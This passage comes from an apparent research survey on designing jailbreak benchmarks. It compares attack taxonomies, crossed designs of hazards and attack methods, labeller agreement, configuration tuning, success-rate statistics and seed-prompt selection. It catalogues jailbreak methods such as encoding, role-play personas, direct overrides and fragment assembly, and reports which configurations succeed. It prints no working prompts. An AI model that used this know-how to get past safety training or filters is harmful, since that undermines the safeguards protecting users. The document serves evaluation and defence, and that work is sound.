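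Sorting attacks by the defence they get past raises a similar difficulty. A chatbot may have a filter that checks the user's message, a model trained to refuse, and another filter that checks the answer. Knowing which of these failed would help the developer see what to fix, but an outside tester usually sees only the final answer. Timm and colleagues explain that disguising a request may help because the model has had less safety training on that form of text, or because the disguise gets past a separate filter. The same encoding attack could therefore belong in different categories for different products.

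Some security frameworks sort threats by the part of the system they affect or by the stage of development. Maple and colleagues accept in the methodology paper that this sorting helps a company decide which team should deal with a threat. But it groups jailbreak prompts with threats such as poisoned training data, which require quite different tests.

Specialists in computer security might prefer to sort by class of cyberattack. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) used 14 classes, including phishing and privilege escalation, and produced about 114,000 prompts by combining 125 harmful requests with 912 ways of rewriting them. In this setting, a class of cyberattack is a kind of harm, because "phishing" describes what the answer would help somebody do, not how the user got the system to answer.

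The table below applies each of these properties to one attack, a request for a phishing email written in a cipher.

| Property | Category for this attack | What a tester must know to assign it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Non-violent crimes | The plain request |
| Class of cyberattack | Phishing | The plain request |
| Method | Encoding | How the attack changed the request |
| Failure of safety training | Probably mismatched generalisation | What the safety training covered |
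| Defence bypassed | A filter, the model's training to refuse, or both | How the product's defences work |

Method is the most practical property for choosing attacks because builders can identify it from the prompts before they test any system, and it stays the same from one system to the next. Builders still need clear rules for applying it, as the disagreement over PAIR and TAP showed. Maple and colleagues set six requirements for a taxonomy suited to choosing attacks. They chose a single hierarchy of methods over several independent dimensions because a hierarchy makes it easier to give each attack one definite place. A builder who also wants to study training failures can record them separately.

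### Using both taxonomies

In a crossed design, the builder chooses requests from a hazard taxonomy and attacks from an attack taxonomy, then tests the combinations. SORRY-Bench comes close to this, although its variations came from earlier studies rather than from a taxonomy of attacks. Xie and colleagues wrote all 440 basic requests as instructions and applied 20 variations in language and form to each, including questions, slang, persuasion, ciphers and translations. They can therefore compare one variation across all the harms, or one harm across all the variations, without the confusion between harm and method described above.

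The cost is the number of prompts. With *H* hazards, *s* seed prompts for each hazard and *M* methods, a full crossed design needs

$$\text{prompts per system} = H \times s \times (M+1)$$

The extra 1 is for the plain seed prompts. SORRY-Bench has 44 × 10 × 21 = 9,240 prompts. Applying 20 methods to one of AILuminate's sets of 12,000 would require 252,000 prompts for each system. With 11 hazards and 24 seed prompts for each, as in version 1.0, the same 20 methods would require 5,544 prompts. Testing several settings of each method, or repeating each prompt, would multiply these figures.

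Reducing the number of seed prompts makes the results less precise. Each combination of a harm and a variation in SORRY-Bench has ten prompts. If five of the ten answers are unsafe, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 76%. Combining all 20 variations gives 200 answers for each harm, but they all come from the same ten requests. If those requests are unusually easy to refuse, adding more attacks won't correct for that. For version 1.0, MLCommons published results by hazard only for all eight tested systems together, partly because it had so few seed prompts and partly because its judge made too many errors.

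Builders can also create a large grid and test only part of it, but how they choose that part matters. Li and colleagues applied several attack methods to about 4,000 questions from SALAD-Bench, producing around 240,000 attacked questions. They tried these on a group of models and kept the 5,000 that most often led to unsafe answers. The resulting test was difficult, and Google's Gemini answered safely 88% of the time on the basic questions and 20% on the attacked ones. But the selection favoured the combinations that had worked best on the models used to choose them, and nothing kept the methods in balance.

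The results by harm are hard to interpret for the same reason. On the basic questions, GPT-4 did worst on toxic content and unfair representation. On the attacked questions, it did worst on harms to people's autonomy and integrity, such as manipulation. Attacks may work especially well for those harms, or the selection may have kept stronger attacks for them than for others.

The team could instead have drawn an equal number of prompts from each combination of harm and method. With 66 categories of harm and, say, ten methods, 5,000 prompts would allow seven or eight per combination. The test would have been easier because it would have kept weak attacks, and the result for any one combination would have been very imprecise. But each method would have had about 500 prompts spread evenly over the harms, enough to compare methods usefully.

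## Building a taxonomy that can select attacks

A builder who wants to draw equal numbers of tests from each method needs a fixed list of methods and a rule for assigning each attack to one. MLCommons published both in February 2026, between the two benchmark releases, as version 0.7 of its jailbreak work. Version 0.7 contains no scores because Maple and colleagues had not yet measured how reliable the judge was on each kind of attack.

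Their procedure has eleven stages, adapted from methods that information-systems researchers use to build classifications. In outline, the team decided what to classify, collected published attacks, drafted a tree of categories, and revised the tree until each collected attack had exactly one place in it.

### Deciding what to classify

The team limited the taxonomy to attacks that a user can carry out in a single message, without access to the model's internals. This excludes poisoned training data, break-ins to the surrounding software, and the long conversations and hidden instructions mentioned earlier. In a long conversation, the attacker adapts to the model's answers, which makes it hard to label the attack or repeat the test under the same conditions.

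The team then chose to divide the whole tree by one principle, which is how the attacker changes the prompt to make the model break its rules. They call this the tree's meta-characteristic. Every division has to reflect a difference in method, so the tree can't have a branch for attacks by beginners or for attacks on banks.

They classified reusable kinds of attack, not individual prompts. In the bookshop example, putting the question inside a role-play would count as a kind of attack, but one customer's story about a retired detective would not.

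### Collecting the attacks

Maple and colleagues searched Google Scholar, IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and arXiv for work that first appeared between 2015 and 2025. Each query combined a term for the model, one for the attack and one for safety or security. They also searched curated lists on GitHub, because several important attacks had circulated among practitioners before anyone published a paper about them.

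They followed PRISMA, a literature review standard that began in medicine. Reviewers who use it choose their databases and search terms in advance, remove duplicates, screen titles and abstracts, and then read the remaining papers in full. They also report how many papers they dropped at each step.

A source had to be in English and describe at least one attack that fits in a single prompt. The team excluded attacks that don't work on modern language models, papers only about defences, and studies of accidental noise such as typing errors. A separate rule admits attacks that suddenly become prominent.

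This protocol improves on choosing attacks by citations because it includes little-known papers that meet the criteria. The team also excluded sources that "lack detail for unambiguous placement", which makes labelling easier but may remove some of the attacks most likely to expose a flaw in the tree.

### Drafting and revising the tree

The first draft of the taxonomy had four families, based on earlier taxonomies and practitioners' knowledge. The team then tried to place every collected attack in it and flagged attacks that fitted several categories, attacks that fitted none, and categories so broad that almost any attack could go in them.

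They first tried to solve each problem by tightening the definitions, and split or merged categories only when that failed. After every change, they reclassified the whole collection. Each division also needed a written criterion so that labellers could see how the branches differed.

When an attack still can't be classified, the team states what is new about it, adds a trial branch and looks for other attacks that work the same way. Their example is a possible branch for attacks that exploit the limit on how much text a model can take in. The team keeps a trial branch only if it makes the classification clearer.

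The revisions end when a full round meets all of these conditions:

- No attack requires a new branch, and no category needs splitting or merging.
- No two categories describe the same method.
- Every category contains at least one real attack.
- Every collected attack has exactly one place.

The tree must also be small enough to use, and its distinctions must make sense to practitioners. Both conditions are matters of judgment. Once the tree was stable, the team wrote a definition for every category, with examples and cues for distinguishing it from neighbouring categories.

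Every category must contain a real attack, so the finished tree has no place for a method that nobody has described. JailbreakRadar's categories had the same limitation. The MLCommons tree is still more useful for finding gaps, because it comes from a broad search and builders can compare a much smaller suite with it.

Iyer and colleagues also included categories for attacks that no paper in their collection mentioned, such as instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. They took these 106 categories, out of 507 in total, from the wider security literature or worked them out from possible threats. The added categories can reveal gaps in the research itself, though some may describe attacks that would never work.

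### Six requirements

Maple and colleagues designed the tree to meet six requirements. The table gives the failure that each one should prevent.

| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Include only single-prompt attacks | A benchmark mixes jailbreak prompts with poisoned training data, so testers can't tell whether the prompt caused a failure |
| Divide attacks by method at the top level | A label such as "policy evasion" covers both ciphers and paraphrases, and hides which defence failed |
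| Give each attack exactly one leaf | One prompt counts towards several categories, which inflates coverage |
| Use one criterion at each division | Some levels divide attacks by intent and others by format, so a new attack has several possible places |
| Define categories that testers can run | A category such as "indirect reasoning abuse" is too vague to turn into prompts |
| Cover the major families | The benchmark concentrates on role-play and omits methods behind many real failures |

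The team also wants categories to keep their meaning from one release to the next, so new methods should become new leaves without old attacks being relabeled. Otherwise, a fall in the success rate of role-play attacks might only reflect a change in what counts as role-play.

### Four families and eight categories

The finished taxonomy has four families, eight categories and seventeen leaves. MLCommons keeps it in a public GitHub repository, and version 1.0 of the benchmark uses it unchanged.

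| Family | Category | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Plain perturbations | Edits the wording of one request by hand while keeping its meaning |
| Perturbation | Transfer perturbations | Develops changes of wording, usually with software, to reuse on many requests |
| Encoding Abuse | Encoding and Unicode tricks | Puts the request in a code or in unusual characters |
| Encoding Abuse | Wrappers and schemas | Places the request inside a rigid format, such as the fields of a data file |
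| Overt Carriers | Direct overrides | Tells the model openly to ignore its rules |
| Overt Carriers | Role-play and templates | Gives the model a persona or a ready-made script with different rules |
| Composition and Ordering | Content framing and deception | Surrounds the request with harmless-looking context |
| Composition and Ordering | Fragment assembly | Splits the request into pieces for the model to join, or uses a search program to arrange the prompt |

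The leaves divide the categories further. For instance, the plain perturbations category has one leaf for changes to individual characters and another for changes to words and phrases.

The published tree also shows how often each method appeared in the evidence the team collected. These figures describe what researchers and practitioners write about, which may differ from what attackers do.

### Placing an attack that uses two methods

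Suppose an attacker asks the model to play a fictional character and writes the harmful request in a cipher. The character belongs under role-play and templates, and the cipher belongs under encoding and Unicode tricks. These categories are in different families, so a labeller would still have to choose between them when labelling by family.

Under the MLCommons rules, an attack that combines a persona with a cipher goes to the leaf for its dominant method. Role-play looks dominant if the persona takes up most of the prompt and the cipher disguises a single word, while encoding looks dominant if the whole request is in cipher and the persona takes up one line.

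But the longest part of a prompt may not be the part that gets past the safeguards. The cipher may matter most in a product whose filter reads only plain text, while the persona may matter most in a model with no filter. The dominant method could then differ between systems, so the attack would no longer have one fixed category.

When no method clearly dominates, version 0.7 leaves the attack out. Maple and colleagues list such compound attacks as future work.

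The one-leaf rule does make the arithmetic cleaner. In a hypothetical suite of 100 attacked prompts, 40 use only role-play, 40 use only encoding and 20 use both. As in the invented results from the first section, role-play gets unsafe answers half the time and encoding one time in ten. The combination gets 16 unsafe answers out of 20. The table shows what the builder would report under four ways of labelling the combined prompts.

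| Label for the 20 combined prompts | Role-play | Encoding | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 36 of 60 (60%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | – |
| Encoding | 20 of 40 (50%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | – |
| Both | 36 of 60 (60%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | – |
| A separate category | 20 of 40 (50%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

The system gave the same 100 answers in every case. When each prompt has one label, the row adds up to 100 prompts and 40 unsafe answers, so readers can calculate the overall attack success rate of 40%. When the combined prompts have both labels, the row adds up to 120 prompts and gives a rate of 47%.

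But the encoding rate is either 10% or 33%, depending on which single label is chosen. A developer might make encoding a priority at 33% but would have little reason to work on it at 10%. Only the separate category shows that the combination is the system's greatest weakness.

Leaving out the combined prompts would also mislead the builder, because encoding would then look useless. Encoding alone gets unsafe answers 10% of the time, the same as the plain seed prompts, but adding it to role-play raises the rate from 50% to 80%.

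Allowing only one place for each attack can also create false gaps. Iyer and colleagues sort attacks into a grid of 24 cells by the attacker's target and the defence the attack gets past. Their cell for images and sounds that disrupt a service is empty because the team put such attacks, which their papers describe, in neighbouring cells.

### How common combinations are

Researchers noticed early that attacks often combine methods. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) made the point while sorting jailbreaks by the level of language they exploit, from spelling to the meaning of a sentence in context. Timm and colleagues write that a jailbreak usually consists of several techniques.

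Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, sorted the methods used in 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks into six classes. Only 38.3% of the templates used methods from a single class. The median template used methods from two classes and three narrower techniques.

Labellers will probably need to choose a dominant method less often than these results suggest. They would have to do so for most attacks if jailbreaks followed the same pattern, but Damianakis and Psounis studied prompts that override the instructions of an application or its user, and they left out datasets made only for jailbreaks. One of their classes also covers everything from plain commands to orders to ignore earlier instructions, and it appears in each of the three most common pairs. MLCommons labellers might treat many of those pairs as one method with an ordinary instruction attached.

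Damianakis and Psounis avoid the question of dominance by labelling pieces of text instead of whole attacks. The role-play written in cipher would get two labels, one for the disguise and one for the fictional situation. Labellers decode any hidden text first so they can check it for other methods. Labelling this way records the combination but produces more labels than attacks, as in the third row of the table above.

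Another solution is to add a category for mixtures, so that every attack keeps a single label. Peláez-González and colleagues have one, as does *JailBound* (2026), whose list of attack types includes "compositional / hybrid attacks". But a builder could fill the category with one combination and miss all the others. Adding a leaf for every pair of the seventeen MLCommons leaves would solve this, but it would take 136 new leaves, not counting combinations of three.

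### Sapienza's strategies and FAR.AI's building blocks

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) at Sapienza University of Rome also built a tree in *Guarding the Guardrails*, but they drew on a red-teaming challenge as well as earlier classifications. They ran a structured challenge in which participants tried to get past a model's safeguards. The resulting taxonomy has 50 strategies in seven families.

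A challenge can find methods that nobody has written about, which a literature search can't do, but its results may reflect the habits of the people who took part. The two teams also had different aims. Giarrusso and colleagues wanted to improve jailbreak detection, and they criticised existing defences for focusing on single messages and covering too few languages. MLCommons left out conversations and changes of language to keep its test easy to repeat.

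The Sapienza families include impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload and obfuscation, but MLCommons has no category for persuasion. A prompt that claims there is an emergency would probably fall under content framing and deception, alongside other kinds of misleading context. A builder could fill that category without testing persuasion, even though Iyer and colleagues found persuasion to be one of the most varied areas in the literature.

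FAR.AI designed its 67 building blocks to be combined. Timm and colleagues call each one a primitive, and a combination of two or more a composite. Once the tester has settled every detail, such as which data format a wrapper uses, the result is a variant, which the tester runs and scores.

Timm and colleagues distinguish core strategies, which are primitives that carry the harmful request, from transformations, which are primitives that change its form, such as encodings. The role-play written in cipher would be a composite, with the cipher as a transformation, so nobody would have to decide which part dominates.

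Primitives can be combined in too many ways for a builder to treat each combination as a category and put several tests in it. Ignoring order and settings, 67 primitives can form 2,211 pairs and 47,905 groups of three, although not all of these make sense.

A builder also needs extra tests to measure what each part of a combined attack contributes. For the role-play in cipher, these are the plain request, the role-play alone, the cipher alone and both together. The MLCommons tree is easier to use for a balanced suite of separate methods, while FAR.AI's scheme is better for finding which methods strengthen each other.

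Timm and colleagues describe their list as a working set of promising and accessible techniques, mostly from public sources, and don't claim that it is complete. They postponed attacks that adapt to the model's answers. A builder could cover all 67 primitives and still not know what share of known methods the suite contains.

### MLCommons grades its own taxonomy

Maple and colleagues compared their taxonomy with eight earlier ones and concluded that only theirs met all six requirements. The Sapienza taxonomy met three, and the others met one or two. The result isn't surprising, since the team wrote the requirements for its own benchmark. Peláez-González and colleagues' taxonomy met only one, but it was meant to explain failures of safety training rather than to help choose test prompts.

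MLCommons claims that the taxonomy is limited to single prompts and that its top level is about methods, and both claims are well supported. There is also good evidence that testers can turn the categories into prompts, because the version 1.0 team implemented twelve attacks that covered all eight categories, though not every leaf.

The claim to use one consistent criterion at each division is weaker. Maple and colleagues say that an attack's class should depend only on what a labeller can observe in the prompt. Yet they separate plain from transfer perturbations partly by whether a person edited one prompt or a program produced changes for reuse. A person and a program can write the same paraphrase, so the prompt may not show which class it belongs to. Version 0.5 had a similar problem with its class of optimisation-based attacks.

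The taxonomy also splits attacks found by automated search between two families. Strings that a search program finds and adds to many requests are transfer perturbations, while attacks in which a program rearranges the prompt belong under Composition and Ordering. This distinction makes sense if the labeller knows how the attacker made the prompt, but it may be hard to apply from the finished text alone.

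Other teams separate the search method from the attack it finds. Iyer and colleagues put search methods in a separate branch with 77 categories and place an attack in their grid based on the resulting prompt. Damianakis and Psounis leave search methods out of their taxonomy and classify only the text those methods produce.

Coverage of the major families is also questionable. Maple and colleagues list translation among the methods to cover, but they exclude attacks that switch language. They also exclude compound attacks with no dominant method. Leaving these out helps them meet the one-leaf requirement, since the labeller never sees the hardest cases, but it makes their coverage less complete.

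### Whether labellers agree

Maple and colleagues want independent labellers to put the same attack in the same leaf. A written rule can't guarantee this agreement, but researchers can test for it by having several people place the same attacks without consulting each other.

In the version 1.0 paper, Maple and colleagues asked nine people to judge whether 40 answers were unsafe and reported a reliability of 0.88 for their agreement. This doesn't show whether the same people would agree on which method an attack used.

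Iyer and colleagues tested the placement of attacks in their own taxonomy. Two experts independently reviewed labels that a language model had proposed for 115 attacks. They chose the same category, out of 507, for 70.4% of the attacks. When the team compared only the cells of the 24-cell grid, agreement rose to 86.1%.

Researchers often correct such figures for lucky matches with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

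$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The experts' kappa was 0.70 for the categories and 0.84 for the cells. With 507 categories to choose from, chance matches are so rare that correcting for them makes almost no difference.

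In 29 of the experts' 34 disagreements, one expert accepted the model's label and the other chose a more specific category in the same part of the tree. Clearer rules about how specific to be might have prevented many of these. In 16 of the 34, the experts also put the attack in different cells of the grid, which is more serious for anyone using the grid to look for gaps.

These figures may be too high, because both experts started from the same proposed label. A second language model that classified 200 attacks from scratch matched the first model's category for 63.0% of them and its cell for 80.5%. The models differed most often on whether an attack relied on disguise or persuasion, and on whether it relied on disguise or direct instructions. MLCommons labellers face similar choices between encoding, framing and overrides.

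Damianakis and Psounis report much closer agreement. They compared their language model's labels with a person's labels on 300 attacks, and the model scored 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. The score runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missing and extra labels against the model. But the person was Damianakis, who helped design the taxonomy, so the result doesn't show how well an outsider could apply it.

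The MLCommons taxonomy has only seventeen leaves, so it should be easier to apply than one with 507 categories, but each leaf contains more varied attacks.

If labellers agreed about the MLCommons leaves as often as the two experts agreed about the grid cells, they would disagree about roughly one attack in seven. This is a rough guess, since the grid also sorts attacks by target. But version 1.0 has twelve attacks for eight categories, so moving a single attack could leave a category empty.

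## Picking the attacks and the test requests

Even if labellers agreed on where every attack belongs, a builder would still have to choose which attacks to run. The MLCommons taxonomy has a category for role-play and templates, for example, but researchers have published many role-play attacks, and most have settings that affect how well they work. The builder also has to choose the harmful requests to rewrite. MLCommons made both choices for version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark.

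### Twelve attacks for eight categories

Maple and colleagues introduced three tiers of attack methods in version 0.7 because each family of attacks can produce far more prompts than anyone could test. Tier 1 methods supply the benchmark's published results, while Tiers 2 and 3 are for wider research and later releases. The team chose Tier 1 methods to spread the tests across the families and keep implementation quality high, so the tier doesn't rank methods by how dangerous or common they are.

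Ideally, a benchmark would have at least one attack for every leaf of the taxonomy. In version 1.0, Maple and colleagues settled for covering at least one leaf in each category. That version has twelve attacks, so at least five of the seventeen leaves have none.

All twelve attacks came from research papers, practitioners' reports or community submissions. When the team collected sources for version 0.7, they prioritized attacks with a clear account of what the attacker can do, tests on safety-trained models, reproducible materials or measured success. A separate rule covers attacks that suddenly become prominent. It lets the benchmark's security group admit an attack if the group agrees that the attack has had substantial press coverage, spread quickly among practitioners or attracted interest from outside standards or benchmarking bodies.

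These rules still favour famous and well-documented attacks, as gathering attacks from papers does, but the taxonomy limits the effect. A famous role-play attack can replace a lesser-known one, but it can't take the place reserved for an encoding attack.

### Finding each attack's best settings

For each attack, the team listed the settings and variants that its original source describes. They tried a range of these configurations on about 15 development prompts, roughly one per hazard, and sent the resulting prompts to three models (Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B). Human reviewers and language-model judges scored the answers. The team then kept the configurations with the highest attack success rates across the three models.

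The team left the development prompts out of the benchmark, which prevents selection bias in the reported scores. With 15 prompts and three models, each configuration gets about 45 answers. Suppose a builder tries ten configurations that all have a true success rate of 40%. Even if the answers are independent, the best of the ten will score about 51% on average, just by luck. Testing the chosen configuration on new prompts removes that luck from the reported score. The builder may still have chosen the wrong configuration, because 45 answers are too few to distinguish configurations that perform similarly.

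Builders can't just copy the settings and success rates from the original papers. Maple and colleagues couldn't reproduce some of the published rates, partly because papers define success differently. Some attacks are also several years old, and others work mainly on the models they were designed for.

Some attacks fail to rewrite certain requests correctly, for instance by leaving the new prompt incomplete. The team replaced these prompts with valid ones from another attack in the same category. This keeps the number of tests per category the same, but the attacks within a category are no longer tested on the same requests. If one attack often fails on long requests, for example, its replacement will get a larger share of them. Replacement also requires a second attack in the category, and with twelve attacks spread over eight categories, at least four categories have only one.

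### Best, average and combined success rates

When a builder chooses the most successful configuration, the category's score estimates how well an attack works after tuning, not how well that kind of attack usually works. This can be sensible for a security test, since real attackers also try different settings. But it favours attacks with many settings, because a builder who tries 36 configurations of one attack and three of another gives the first many more chances of a high score.

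In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argue that researchers should report results for all the configurations they test. They propose two measures to accompany the best success rate. The Variant Sensitivity Measure shows how far the best configuration is above the average:

$$\text{Variant Sensitivity Measure} = \frac{\text{best rate} - \text{mean rate}}{\text{best rate}}$$

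It is 0 if all configurations work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of prompts on which at least one configuration succeeds.

The researchers tested two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 requests from HarmBench. For PAIR, they combined three sets of instructions for the attacking model with one, two or three rounds of rewriting, which gave nine configurations. Bijection learning teaches the target model an invented code through examples and then sends the request in that code. They tried every combination of six levels for two of its settings, which gave 36 configurations.

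| Attack and model | Configurations | Best rate | Mean rate | Variant Sensitivity Measure | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR on Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning on Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning on Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

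For bijection learning on Mistral-7B, the best success rate, 81%, is about five times the mean. A benchmark builder who reported only the best rate would greatly overstate how well the attack usually performs.

The same results show a risk in choosing attacks by success rate alone, which Maple, Kumar and Tapwal don't discuss. One setting is the number of letters that the code leaves unchanged. On all three models, the best configuration leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so by the paper's own definition it doesn't encode the request. On Mistral-7B, the six configurations that change no letters succeeded on 49% to 81% of the prompts, while the 30 that do change letters averaged 6% and reached 28% at most. A builder who looked only at success rates would choose an unencoded request as the encoding attack, so that test wouldn't measure the effect of encoding.

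The high Union Coverage figures are harder to interpret. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argue that different configurations succeed on different prompts, so a developer who defends only against the most successful one will miss some successful attacks. But using 36 configurations also gives the attack 36 tries at each prompt. If each try succeeded independently 15.9% of the time, at least one would succeed on 99.8% of prompts, which is almost the same as what they found on Mistral-7B. To show that variety matters, they would need to run the best configuration 36 times and compare its coverage with that of the 36 different configurations.

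They also answer the objection that the best rate should be reported because it shows what an attacker can achieve. They agree that it is useful, but point out that an attacker can try several configurations. Reporting the other results takes little extra work, since builders have usually run several configurations already. Their evidence is limited to two attacks on small open models. Even so, listing the configurations tested, with the success rate of each, would help readers judge whether a category's score is typical.

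Maple leads both this work and the MLCommons benchmark. The version 1.0 paper acknowledges that a success rate may reflect only one configuration, but keeps the measure because it is familiar and allows comparison with earlier work.

The number of tries each attack is allowed can reverse a comparison between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that uses a nested fictional scenario. On the Vicuna model, the rewriting attack led by 32 percentage points when it could produce up to 25 answers per request and the fictional attack could produce only one. When the team limited both to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The team also changed how the rewriting attack searched, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

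### Variation from one run to the next

Results can change between runs even with identical settings. Many attacks use randomness to search for a prompt, and both the tested system and the judge may respond differently each time.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured this variation for four attacks, including PAIR and TAP, on five open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used two versions of Llama Guard as judges and ran each attack five times from different random starting points. They tested only ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move a success rate by ten percentage points. An appendix gives the number of prompts as 1,000, but they came from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests.

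Success rates depended heavily on the judge. When Monteuuis and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the judge classified it as harmful ten times in a row, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. PAIR's rate fell from 96% to 80%. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from its verdicts. Under the ten-verdict rule, one attack's success rate was 32% at a temperature of 1 and 86% at zero.

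The ten-verdict rule is much stricter than a single verdict, so Monteuuis and colleagues go too far in concluding that single verdicts inflate success rates. If a judge correctly calls an answer harmful 90% of the time, it will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. A majority vote would reduce the effect of chance without rejecting so many harmful answers. Setting the temperature to zero makes the verdicts repeatable, but the judge can repeat the same mistake.

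Starting the attack from a different random point changed most success rates by at most 20 percentage points, though one combination of attack and judge varied by 50. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, so Monteuuis and colleagues think one run is enough to rank attacks. They recommend averaging at least three runs to estimate a success rate.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives more reason to repeat the attack. It ran one automated attack three times against the same undefended model and compared which requests succeeded. The average correlation between runs was 0.62. Scoring identical answers twice, using a majority of several verdicts each time, gave a correlation of 0.93, so in this case the attack varied much more than the judge.

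The two studies measured different things. An attack could succeed on half the requests in every run, but on a different half each time. The overall success rate would then be stable even though the results for individual requests varied. This matters for a benchmark with few prompts per hazard, because one run may happen to produce strong prompts for privacy and weak ones for hate. Generating several versions of each attacked prompt would reduce the problem.

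### How the filter shapes the baseline

The harmful requests need as much care as the attacks, because the Resilience Gap depends on how systems answer them before any attack. MLCommons took the 1,200 seed prompts for version 0.5 from a public AILuminate demonstration set. For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues started with AILuminate's public practice set of about 12,000 prompts and reduced it to 264:

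1. They sent the prompts to 12 systems and scored the answers with the benchmark's judge.
2. They kept only prompts that produced an unsafe answer from at least two systems.
3. Within each hazard, they ranked these prompts by the number of systems that answered safely, and kept the top 75.
4. Two reviewers chose 24 of the 75. They preferred short, direct and grammatical requests that had a clear harmful aim and would be easy to rewrite with many kinds of attack.

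Requiring two unsafe answers gives some evidence that a request is harmful and that systems can fail on it. Favouring prompts with many safe answers ensures that most systems have a safeguard for the attack to break.

Together, these rules largely determine the baseline on the 12 screening systems. Prompts with exactly two unsafe answers and ten safe ones rank highest. If a hazard has at least 75 such prompts, every candidate for that hazard will have an unsafe-response rate of about 17% on those systems. The rate can differ on other systems, and it was 11% for the eight that MLCommons tested.

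The baseline doesn't measure how often a system gives unsafe answers to harmful requests in general, because the filter removes requests that all 12 systems refused, however dangerous, and many that most systems answered. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the seed prompts aren't a random sample of each hazard. Removing the requests that systems refuse most reliably could make the Resilience Gap smaller, since attacks can increase unsafe answers the most on those requests.

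The filter is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in ten. Among 1,000 requests that all 12 systems answer safely, about 230 would then receive exactly two false flags. These would tie for the highest rank and could fill all 75 places. The human reviewers are the main protection against this, because they can reject requests with no clear harmful aim. A builder could also have people check the answers flagged as unsafe before ranking the requests.

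The public practice set creates another difficulty. If a developer has trained a model to refuse these exact prompts, the model will look safer at baseline than it is. If that training doesn't help against the rewritten versions, which MLCommons keeps secret, the Resilience Gap will be too large. MLCommons plans to choose future seed prompts from AILuminate's hidden official set.

### When a tested system helped to make the attacks

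Some attacks use a language model to write or improve their prompts. If that model is also being tested, the attack may work unusually well against it. MLCommons therefore excludes any model that helped create attacks or choose their configurations.

In version 1.0 the rule failed for one system. One attack used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate its prompts, and the benchmark also tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, a compressed version of the same model. It was also one of the three models the team had used to choose configurations. Maple and colleagues discovered the overlap only after collecting the answers. They kept both the system and the attack in the results, but warned that the system's Resilience Gap might be too large.

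They did calculate a limit on the effect of the affected attack. It was one of eleven in the final analysis, because the team had dropped the twelfth after finding a problem with the judge. Let *R* be the system's unsafe-response rate across all eleven attacks, and *a* its rate for the affected attack. If each attack contributes equally, removing this one lowers the overall rate by

$$R-\frac{11R-a}{10}=\frac{a-R}{10}\leq\frac{1-R}{10}$$

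Removing the affected attack would lower a system's unsafe-response rate most if that attack had succeeded every time. For example, a rate of 40% could fall by at most 6 percentage points. Maple and colleagues found that removing the attack wouldn't change the system's grade.

But removing one attack doesn't remove all of the advantage attackers had against this system, because the team had also used Qwen to help choose settings for the other attacks. To estimate the remaining advantage, the team could choose the settings again using only the other two models. If the choices stayed the same, Qwen's part in the tuning made no difference. If they changed, the team could test the system with the new settings and compare the results.

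A similar problem can arise when a model helps to choose the requests. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, used models to filter its questions, which could have inflated the scores of related models. To check for this, it compared 15 models from the same families as the filtering models with three unrelated ones on 2,345 questions. The paper also argues that if the filtering had caused a bias, the exact model that did the filtering should score higher than other members of its family. This check is useful because a developer's careful training could also raise the scores of a whole family.

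Catching an overlap before testing takes much less work than catching it afterward. For version 1.1, MLCommons plans to keep a list of the models that generate attacks or judge answers, and compare it with the proposed systems before collecting any results. The comparison will use the underlying model, not the name a hosting company gives it. The list should also include models that helped choose configurations or screen seed prompts.

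### Filling one category

Suppose a builder needs an attack for the encoding category. The following procedure would avoid the main problems above:

1. **Decide what the score should mean.** A release test may need the strongest encoding attack, while a comparison of methods needs a typical one.
2. **List the available attacks by leaf.** Merge different names for the same attack, and start with a leaf that the suite doesn't yet cover.
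3. **List the models involved.** Compare those that will write prompts, tune settings, screen requests or judge answers with the systems to be tested.
4. **Test several configurations on development prompts.** Give each the same number of tries, include the plain requests for comparison, and check that the finished prompts really are encoded.
5. **Choose according to the purpose.** For a worst-case test, take the configuration with the highest success rate. For a typical result, draw several at random from a stated list. In both cases, publish the best and mean rates if doing so is safe.
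6. **Generate the final prompts from new requests.** Repeat any random search at least three times, and have a spare encoding attack ready for requests that the chosen one can't rewrite.

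## Checking coverage and balance

After filling each category, a builder still needs to check how well the finished suite represents the taxonomy. MLCommons calls its taxonomy the backbone of its benchmark because it governs coverage, the balance of the sample and how readers can interpret the results. A builder can check coverage and balance with simple arithmetic, given each attack's place in the taxonomy and the number of prompts it contributes.

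### Coverage at each level

Coverage is the share of a taxonomy's categories in which a suite has at least one test. It depends on which level of the taxonomy an auditor counts. The twelve attacks in version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark cover all four families and all eight categories. But each attack belongs to a single leaf, so they cover at most 12 of the 17 leaves (71%), and could cover as few as 8 (47%) if some share a leaf. MLCommons keeps the attacks secret, so outsiders can't narrow this range.

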